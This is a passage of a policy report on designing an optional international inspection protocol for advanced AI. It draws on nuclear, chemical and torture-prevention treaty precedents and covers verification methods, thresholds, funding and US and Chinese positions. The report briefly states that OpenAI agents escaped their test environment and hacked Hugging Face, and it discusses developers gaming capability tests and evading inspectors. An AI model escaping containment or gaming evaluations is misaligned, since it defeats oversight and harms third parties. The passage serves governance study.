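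ICAO's assembly called these audits mandatory, but each one still required the state's consent. Governments gave it because a refusal would have looked bad to passengers, insurers and the American authorities. The audits were also fairly easy to accept because ICAO's auditors mainly check whether the national regulator has the necessary laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines. An AI body could likewise check whether a government supervises its AI companies properly, and it would not have to send foreign inspectors into the companies' data centres. However, it would miss any problems the government missed, and it would need agreed safety standards to audit against. ICAO had been writing such standards since the 1940s, but hardly any exist for AI.

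### Two protocols on inspection

The closest legal parallel to the Additional Protocol is the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, which lets outside inspectors visit places of detention. The 1984 convention forbids torture but gives outsiders no general right to make such visits, which Costa Rica had proposed in 1980. A UN working group began drafting the protocol in 1992. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2002 by 127 votes to four, and it took effect in June 2006 after its twentieth ratification.

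A state that joins agrees in advance to let the independent experts of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture visit any place of detention and speak to prisoners in private. The state can object to a particular visit only temporarily and for urgent reasons, such as a natural disaster or serious disorder. Each state must also set up its own national body to make visits throughout the year, which is sensible because the subcommittee's 25 part-time experts cannot monitor the world's prisons by themselves.

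About 95 of the convention's roughly 175 parties have joined this optional treaty, but the United States, China and Russia have not. Joining has not guaranteed that inspectors get in. In October 2022 the subcommittee suspended a visit to Australia because two Australian states would not let the experts into some places of detention. Still, the treaty shows that governments can add optional, intrusive inspection to an existing convention without amending the convention or the UN Charter.

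The Biological Weapons Convention shows how the same idea can fail. The treaty, signed in 1972, has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations, allowed visits and set up an organisation to carry them out. By the spring of 2001 the chairman had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. In July the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of the US biodefence programme and drug companies. The other governments could have gone ahead without the United States but chose not to.

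The American objection had some force. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and there is no biological equivalent of a significant quantity of uranium. But the negotiators of the Additional Protocol heard similar complaints about trade secrets and found ways to address them. They had the advantage of an existing agency with trained inspectors, which had prepared the draft and tested parts of it in the field, and whose Board could approve the result by majority vote. The biological negotiators had no such agency and worked by consensus.

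| Route | States it binds | Time taken | Ways out | New right of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | Each state that concludes one | Nearly six years from Iraq's admission to the model text | End the safeguards agreement, usually by leaving the NPT | Yes, on conditions |
| Chemical attribution vote | None directly; it gives the staff a new task | Seven months after the veto | Another vote, or a refusal to fund it | No |
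| Health regulations, 2024 amendments | Every party that does not opt out | About three years, including negotiation | Reject them before the deadline | No |
| Aviation audits | Each state that signs a memorandum | About three years from voluntary to universal | Refuse the next audit | Yes, mainly to the regulator |
| Torture prevention protocol | Each state that ratifies | Fourteen years from the first drafting session | One year's notice | Yes, to any place of detention |
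| Biological weapons protocol | None | Failed after six and a half years | Not applicable | Visits, in the draft only |

Every route that gave inspectors a new right of entry required each state to agree individually, and the faster methods worked because they required less of states.

### Which treaty could carry an AI protocol?

In law, a protocol is a treaty. Governments could write one on AI and attach it to almost any convention, and it would bind whoever ratified it. They would do this to gain something from the parent treaty, such as its membership, its staff, or an obligation that inspectors could check. Attaching the protocol helps only if the organisation behind the parent treaty is competent to inspect AI.

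The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons seems well suited to this. It is a short framework with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, and a state has to accept only two of them to join. Its members have been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, since 2014. In November 2023 they told a group of experts to work out the elements of an instrument, without deciding in advance what form it would take. A new protocol is therefore possible, but governments have not committed to one, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

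Even a binding protocol would do little to help inspect advanced AI. It would cover particular weapons and how armed forces use them, and a general-purpose model in a commercial data centre is not a weapon in that sense. The convention has no inspectorate, and because its members decide by consensus, any one of them could block a proposal to create one.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, has a treaty specifically about AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, and Canada and Japan signed in 2025. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council members, and it had not met that requirement a year after it opened.

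The convention requires governments to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties report to each other on what they have done. The exemptions are large:

- A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests.
- National defence is outside its scope altogether.
- Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt, unless the testing could itself interfere with human rights or democracy.

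The exemption for research would be the most troublesome for an inspection protocol, because inspectors might well want to examine a powerful model while a company is still training it. A protocol could set that exemption aside for the states that joined, but it could not do the same for national defence, because the Council's founding statute excludes defence from its work. Like the IAEA, the Council would then lack legal competence even if states were willing. China took no part in the negotiations and could join only if every existing party supported inviting it.

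The Council of Europe has experience with inspections. Its committee for the prevention of torture has visited prisons and police stations since 1990, and every member state has accepted those visits. A protocol to its framework convention on AI would be legally sound for civilian AI already in use, mainly in Europe, but it would not cover most of what worries people about the most advanced systems.

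This leaves the UN itself, which has the widest competence of any international organisation. In 1996, on the day it turned the WHO away, the Court answered a very similar question from the General Assembly, because the Assembly may concern itself with arms and nearly everything else. AI is well within the Assembly's remit. Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel* records that the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments on 26 August 2025. Neither the panel nor the dialogue has any power to inspect.

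The UN General Assembly could adopt the text of an AI inspection treaty, open it for signature, and have UN staff support a body of inspectors, as it did for prisons. This would not require amending the UN Charter. The Security Council could go further and order inspections without the host's consent, as it did in Iraq, but either the United States or China could veto that.

So the UN is the best legal home among the existing organisations, but AI inspection there would only loosely resemble the Additional Protocol. The protocol extended a decades-old inspection system for checking a commitment that nearly every state had already made. The UN has no inspectors who understand AI, and its members have made no general commitment about AI, so almost everything would be new.

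### Paying for the inspectors

Even if the IAEA's members agreed to give it an AI role, they have shown no willingness to give it more money. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) puts the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, of which about €171 million goes to nuclear verification. The Secretariat had asked only for an increase to match inflation, which it put at 3.8 per cent a year. Members kept the budget flat instead, leaving it about 7 per cent short of matching inflation by 2027. A further €159 million of operational work planned for 2026 has no regular funding and depends on donations.

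A small AI inspectorate with 100 staff at €200,000 each, including travel and equipment, would cost €20 million a year. That is less than governments and companies routinely spend on a small part of one large data centre. Within a frozen IAEA budget, however, it would take the equivalent of 12 per cent of the money for nuclear inspection, at a time when the Agency has unanswered questions about 440 kilograms of Iranian uranium.

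Under Article XIV of the Statute, the Agency divides its inspection costs among all its members, broadly in line with the UN's scale of contributions. On the scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States and China together owe about 42 per cent. The two countries with the most to inspect would therefore be the two largest funders of the inspections, and either could cause a crisis by paying late. Many smaller members would object to paying for inspectors to visit data centres in other countries.

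Donations are quicker to arrange. ICAO relied on them for its early voluntary assessments, and the OPCW drew on them for its work in Syria. But donors can stop whenever they like, and an inspectorate funded by gifts from a few governments will look like their instrument even if it isn't. Donations also don't give a body legal authority it lacks. Article XIV lets the IAEA accept voluntary contributions, but it can spend them only on its own functions.

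The inspected parties could pay instead. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries that declared chemical weapons had to pay for destroying them and, in principle, for inspectors to verify the destruction. The IAEA's Statute likewise lets the Agency recover some costs from the parties to a bilateral or multilateral arrangement. For AI, governments could charge the owners of large data centres. Spread over 100 data centres, the €20 million would come to €200,000 each, a tiny fraction of their electricity bills. Governments would want to fix the fee in advance and have it paid into a common fund, so that inspectors' salaries did not depend on keeping any particular company happy.

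## What would an optional AI inspection protocol have to contain?

The Additional Protocol could be fairly short because the NPT already contained the promise not to build weapons, and the safeguards agreements already provided a way to refer cases to the Security Council. AI has no equivalent of either. No treaty in force stops a government or its companies from training a particular kind of model, or requires them to disclose that they are training it. An inspector in an AI data centre could count the chips and read the logs, but would have no rule to check them against.

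### Something to verify

A protocol could require only that each government declare its large data centres and training runs, and that inspectors check that the declaration is correct and complete. That would help two rivals who each suspect the other of running a secret project. But it would not stop a government from continuing a dangerous training run that it had declared and inspectors had confirmed.

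Negotiators could instead write the missing duty into the protocol itself, for example a ban on training above a certain size. The protocol would then effectively be a new arms control treaty, and negotiators would have to agree on the limit before agreeing on the inspections.

José Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), consider a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details to later protocols. Governments protected the ozone layer this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them to cooperate but did not require them to cut any chemical, and the Montreal Protocol set limits two years later. But governments may join a convention, take the credit and never accept a protocol. Villalobos and Maas therefore favour a hybrid, with a wide scope and specific obligations on matters where governments already agree. If the convention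 itself required each member to declare its largest data centres, inspectors under a later protocol would have declarations to check.

The choice of duty also determines how much inspectors must find out, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains. To enforce a cap on how many AI chips a country owns, inspectors have to find all the large clusters but don't need to know what the chips are doing. To confirm that a company ran a promised computation, they only need to check that computation. But if a government promises that nobody on its territory is training a forbidden model, inspectors must find every large cluster and account for everything it does. An optional protocol would be much easier to launch if it began with one of the narrower promises.

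### What the current proposals specify

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, expanded the IAEA's distinction between whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no large hidden clusters. They need to do all four well, because anyone trying to cheat will exploit the one they do worst.

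They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks:

- security features inside the AI chips
- devices that tap the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals, combined with checks that repeat some of the declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three layers could start soon, though nobody knows how reliable they would be. The technical layers need much more research, and a determined state could probably evade today's versions. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing insecure chips with four million new ones would cost $120 billion.

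They do not set an exact threshold, but their methods are for work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is far more specific. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much more capable than people. The paper's draft treaty measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and clusters by their equivalent in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

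| Activity | Threshold | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above $10^{24}$ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above $10^{23}$ operations | Banned |
| Other training | Above $10^{22}$ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it beforehand |
| Owning a cluster of chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must keep it in a declared, monitored facility |

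Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would reach $10^{22}$ operations in about a week and $10^{24}$ in two years. The upper limit of $10^{24}$ is strict, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about three times that many operations to train its V3 model.

Countries could not comfortably stay out of this treaty, unlike the Additional Protocol. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, and could sabotage or even bomb a project that seemed to be heading for superintelligence.

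The Additional Protocol has had little influence on these designs. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for interviewing researchers, although Article 6 does not list interviews among the things inspectors may do. They took their surprise inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) credits the protocol with environmental sampling and checks on plant designs, although the IAEA was already doing some of both without it. The paper also proposes closer scrutiny of an AI operator if its chips' behavior does not match its declarations, a credible outsider reports a breach, a scheduled report does not arrive, or a training run exceeds an agreed size. It compares this to a special inspection, but most of these triggers are closer to the "question or inconsistency" that justifies a visit under the protocol.

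### Translating the clauses

| Subject | Additional Protocol | Possible AI version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Buildings, mines, research and manufacturing | Data centres, individual chips and planned training runs | Many chips are already in use, and some were smuggled |
| Declared sites | Visits at 24 hours' notice, or two hours on a nuclear site | The same, plus permanent instruments | A visit shows which chips are there, but not what they did last month |
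| Undeclared sites | Access to resolve a question or inconsistency | The same, with a watch on the exits | The owner can move the chips and delete the records |
| Secrets | Managed access | Tests on sealed computers that release only a result | The model is both the thing to inspect and the main secret |
| Updates | The Board can change two technical lists | A technical body can change the thresholds | A new threshold changes what members have promised |
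| Refusal | The Board, then the Security Council | Closer inspection, a pause, then loss of chip supplies | The United States and China can veto action by the Security Council |

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each government would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, and would update the register at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Owners would need approval to move chips, and would have to count broken ones as working until inspectors had seen them destroyed. These rules resemble the bookkeeping for uranium more than the Additional Protocol's looser descriptions of buildings and factories.

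Chips should be registered as well as buildings, because inspectors may not be able to find all the buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that data centres full of AI chips may not look distinctive enough to be found reliably. It cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, any of which might have room for some AI chips. New chips are easier to follow because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Existing chips are harder to follow, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

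Managed access would need the most rethinking. The owner of a centrifuge workshop can cover a machine while inspectors count the finished tubes, but inspectors at an AI company may need to test the model itself, whose weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) are probably the most valuable thing in the building. Baker and colleagues suggest a "trusted cluster" of computers that the inspectors would supply and secure, while the company controlled what left the room. The company would load its model, the inspectors would run their tests, and only a small result would come out, perhaps "pass" or "fail". Scher and colleagues would let inspectors examine training code and data at the site but not take data away. They would also allow less physical access at sensitive military and intelligence facilities, which is probably unavoidable but gives anyone cheating an obvious place to hide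 the work.

Thresholds would need frequent revision. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once took $10^{24}$ operations would take a twenty-seventh of that after three years, and their 16 chips could train it in 27 days instead of two years. Their draft lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lasts beyond thirty days only if an Executive Council approves it. At first the council would consist of only the United States and China, so every other member would be accepting in advance whatever limit those two chose.

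The Montreal Protocol has a fairer way to update its limits. Its members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that also meets certain conditions, and the change binds all members without ratification. But members may never use such a power, just as they have never used the power to amend the Additional Protocol's annexes. A safer clause would lower the AI threshold every year unless members voted to stop it.

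If a government refuses to cooperate, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more intensively, then demand more intrusive checks. In an extreme case, the inspectors could require the operator to switch off its chips until it answered. This last step has no counterpart in the Additional Protocol and would be a useful addition. It would stop whatever the declared chips were doing and push the owner to settle the matter quickly, because an idle data centre loses money every day.

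### A declared data centre of one gigawatt

Suppose a company declares a one-gigawatt data centre, about the size of the largest now operating. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, as before, the site can run about 670,000 chips. The company says it uses half of them to train a new model and half to answer customers' questions.

Counting the chips is the easy part, because inspectors don't need to look at all 670,000. If one chip in a hundred were missing, a random check of 300 serial numbers would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one gap. Inspectors would also look for chips in places that supposedly had none. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests putting cameras in such places and using satellite pictures to detect the construction of secret rooms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, but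 notes that it takes a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Establishing what the chips have been doing is much harder. Inspectors could try to balance the books as they do for uranium:

$$U = Nrt - D$$

$N$ is the number of chips running, $r$ is the number of operations each performs per second, $t$ is the time in seconds, and $D$ is the computation the company has declared. $U$ is the computation unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second in practice. At that rate the whole site would perform about $5 \times 10^{27}$ operations in 90 days, and could reach the draft treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ in 25 minutes.

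An error of 1 per cent in the inspectors' measurements could therefore hide about $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, or fifty times the limit. Even a violation of the size Baker and colleagues want to catch, such as 5,000 chips working for three months, would use less than 1 per cent of the site's capacity. They acknowledge that external sensors are best suited to cases where a small undeclared fraction does not matter much, but it would matter at a site this large.

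So inspectors would need other evidence. They could repeat random segments of the declared training on their own computers and see whether the results matched, although a company might learn to fake records that pass. They could also limit the speed of the connections between the chips that serve customers. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires far more traffic between chips than running one, so this limit would make those chips nearly useless for training.

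*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on a data centre's external connection that would record the time and a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving. If inspectors later asked about a period, the company would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. Inspectors would not need to read the traffic as it passes, which protects the company's secrets. The site would also need physical security to stop people from carrying data out on disks, which the device would not record.

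### A suspected hidden cluster

Suppose one government tells the inspectors that a metal foundry in another country contains 5,000 undeclared H100s. The chips would draw about 7.5 megawatts, and electric furnaces would plausibly explain both the power and the heat.

Inspectors might never have found this cluster without the tip. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists customs records and whistleblowers as other possible sources of evidence, and these might work better than satellites when a building looks like a foundry. Inspectors may also need to look for more than specialised AI chips, since *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) leaves open whether someone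 could break an agreement with consumer graphics chips or ordinary processors.

Under rules like the Additional Protocol's, the inspectorate's staff would ask the government to explain anything they questioned, then give 24 hours' notice of a visit. Scher and colleagues also propose 24 hours' notice, but their Executive Council must first approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block any inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. An AI protocol should copy that rule, although governments might not use it. No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

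Scher and colleagues suggest that officials could watch the building during the 24 hours' notice and search any vehicle that left, a good idea that the nuclear protocol lacks. This would help because the 5,000 chips would fit in 625 ordinary eight-chip servers, which a well-organised owner could start loading onto lorries as soon as the notice arrived.

Delay would help a cheat much more than it does in the nuclear case. The cluster could pass $10^{24}$ operations in a little over two days. In the seven months that Iran kept inspectors waiting in 2020, these chips could perform about ninety times as many. The Iranian sites still held uranium particles when inspectors got in, but computation leaves no such residue, and the owner could have wiped any records. Inspectors at an empty foundry might find heavy cables, cooling pipes and marks on the floor where the racks had stood. These would suggest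 that somebody had run a data centre there, but would not show whether it had trained a dangerous model or rendered animated films.

The protocol should therefore treat a missed deadline as a breach in itself, without requiring inspectors to show what they would have found. It should also rely more on people, since a project of this size needs electricians, suppliers and engineers, any of whom might talk. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model listed 287 contributors, according to Baker and colleagues. But as AI does more of the engineering, a secret project will need fewer people, and this evidence will weaken too.

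Because models can be copied, inspectors have very little chance of taking away one that already exists, though they have a reasonable chance of preventing the creation of a large new one. A kilogram of plutonium can only be in one place, so a state that hands it over no longer has it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors could watch a company delete it and not know whether another copy existed. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had already trained with more than $10^{24}$ operations by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Their draft only limits further training and doesn't try to recall these models.

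### The access that AI companies already give

Some outsiders already see more inside AI companies than any treaty inspector is likely to. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent teams test early versions of its models before release, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, went further in February and March 2026 and studied the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reports that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the working notes a model writes before it answers).

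Anthropic and OpenAI have since given evaluators more regular access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

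These terms would be a good starting point for the clause on secrets. For METR's report on the four companies, the companies could withhold information from publication, but METR stated publicly whether anything it had to leave out was important to its conclusions. Negotiators should copy this arrangement for treaty inspectors, which would let a company protect its secrets without letting it quietly remove the main finding.

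The arrangements are less useful as a model for the rest of a protocol. Companies admit evaluators voluntarily, and no treaty obliges them to continue. Evaluators can assess the models a company shows them, but they have no right to search for data centres it hasn't disclosed. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it depends on companies for access and free use of their models. It was able to assess models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement because anyone can download them.

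### The European Union's optional code

The EU already has an optional text attached to a binding law. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market. The makers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes in detail how to do this. A company can sign the code and use it to show that it complies with the law, or decline and show compliance some other way, but its legal duties are the same. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

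The code is backed by a duty that applies to everyone and an authority to enforce it, which a free-standing AI protocol would lack. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. They come from the Act, so a company can't escape them by refusing the code. The inspectors' extra powers under the Additional Protocol, by contrast, are in the optional text, so a government can avoid them by refusing it.

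The Act also has a workable clause for updates. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, ten times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The Commission can change that figure without ratification by national parliaments, through a decision that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object.

But the Act is a law about products. It does not cover AI that governments use exclusively for military or national security purposes or provide for inspectors to look for secret clusters, and a treaty between rival powers would need to do both.

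### Choosing what to measure

The IAEA's significant quantities are based on physics and have lasted for decades, but any measure for AI will become outdated much faster. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation went into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A company can at least estimate the amount of computation beforehand, and an inspector can try to check it.

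In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported. The yardstick they suggested was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the word (or piece of a word) that actually came next, and $n$ is the number of words in the test. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better. The test appeals to an inspector because it takes little computing power and gives a single number, which reflects better training methods that a count of operations misses.

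Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article.

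Kaplan's objections seem strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only limit in a treaty. A company would have a strong incentive to make its model score badly on the test, and inspectors would then be measuring the one ability it had stopped trying to improve. Inspectors also can't use perplexity to decide where to look, because they need the model before they can test it. Negotiators would do better to use computation and chip numbers to decide what a state must declare and where inspectors may go. They could then use a set of ability tests to decide what happens to the models inspectors find. Developers can game those tests too, so inspectors would have to keep some of the tests secret and replace the whole set often.

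## Would the states and companies that build advanced AI accept such a protocol?

The states and companies that build advanced AI would probably not accept such a protocol yet. The United States government rejects any global body with power over AI. China says it favours international oversight, but it has not publicly offered to let inspectors into its data centres. The leading American companies want countries to be able to check each other's commitments, but have not said who should do the checking. An optional protocol might still attract many other governments, particularly those that need American chips, but most of the work inspectors would want to see happens in the United States and China.

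### Whose signature counts

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had catalogued, and China about 15 per cent. These shares are rough, because the catalogue covered only a minority of the world's AI chips. On those figures, inspectors could reach about a quarter of the computing power if every country except the United States joined, and about a tenth if China stayed out too.

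A company in a member country could avoid inspection by renting chips in a country that had not joined. China is also unlikely to limit its own companies while American ones remain unrestricted, so if either country stays out, the other probably will too. Inspectors would then be left checking countries like Norway and Brazil, which hardly anyone suspects of secretly training the most powerful models.

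The countries that supply chips matter because their sales records would let inspectors check what a buyer had declared. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, South Korea makes most of the fast memory they need, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan could not simply sign the protocol, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. But the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under an older arrangement involving the United States, so lawyers could probably find a way round this.

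Countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia host large data centres or plan to. If they did not accept the protocol, a company could escape inspection by building there.

### The American position

American officials repeatedly opposed global governance of AI in 2026. In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, rejected a global framework for AI at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology in his speech to the UN General Assembly, as quoted in Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as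 quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Trump made the point again to Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

None of this rules out an agreement with China alone, or having Americans check American companies. On 29 September Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's name for AI). On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White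 House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies set a January date for board reviews.

The accord is not binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and the companies will hire their own auditors. China cannot use the accord to check anything. It could still make a later protocol easier, because a company with working controls and an outside auditor would need much less work to prepare a declaration for inspectors. A government that supervised those auditors could also show that oversight to an international body, as aviation regulators do.

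### The Chinese position

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. He presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and share the technology with poorer countries, and did not propose inspections. China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi, in Shenzhen, urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control.

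China gives up little by supporting oversight for now. It has less computing power than the United States, so limits on the leader would suit it, and it could veto any attempt by the Security Council to impose inspections. Its own nuclear protocol is narrow. But it has accepted hundreds of inspections of its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where the United States and other rivals accept the same rules. China may therefore not always refuse AI inspections, but nobody will know until another government offers it equal terms.

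### What the two have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In September they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating.

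After Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that a human must always be involved in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has to prove that it is keeping this promise, and it is hard to see how an outsider could check.

The hotline comparison is apt, but it suggests that inspections could be slow to follow. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and didn't let each other's inspectors into missile bases until 25 years later.

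### The UN's part

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel publishes assessments, and in September it described how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This work is useful, but the panel has no power to demand evidence from a company that wants to keep an incident quiet.

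In the 2026 UN General Assembly debate, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. Britain wants a single set of global standards and plans to pursue it when it chairs the G20 in 2027 (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Russia's delegate told the Security Council that each state should decide its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, so at least two permanent members, Russia and the United States, are likely to resist an inspection protocol.

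### How the companies' request has changed

OpenAI did much to popularize the phrase "IAEA for AI". In May 2023 its leaders at the time, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced AI projects. An international authority would inspect systems above some threshold of ability or computing power, require audits and restrict how companies used them. The three expected companies to adopt parts of this voluntarily first and governments to follow.

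The next month, Guterres said he liked the idea but that only member states could create such an agency. His advisory body on AI decided in 2024 not to recommend one yet. Altman was still asking for an IAEA for AI at the New Delhi summit in 2026.

By September Altman was putting more weight on standards. OpenAI asked the United States to lead work on them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026). Altman told the Security Council that common standards would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, came closer to asking for a protocol. He proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and systems to verify that states kept their commitments,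 according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that when Altman and Brockman proposed limits on AI's abilities in November 2026, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that did not. They did suggest a yardstick. The 2023 proposal included an inspector, though it set no exact limit either.

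The companies have a commercial reason to want binding rules. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and a rule that applied to everyone would keep it from falling behind. But OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models within about a week of first calling for a slower pace, according to ABC News. Their public support makes it harder for American officials to argue that inspection would ruin the industry, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept a specific inspection, especially by a foreign inspector.

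### The case for starting with willing states

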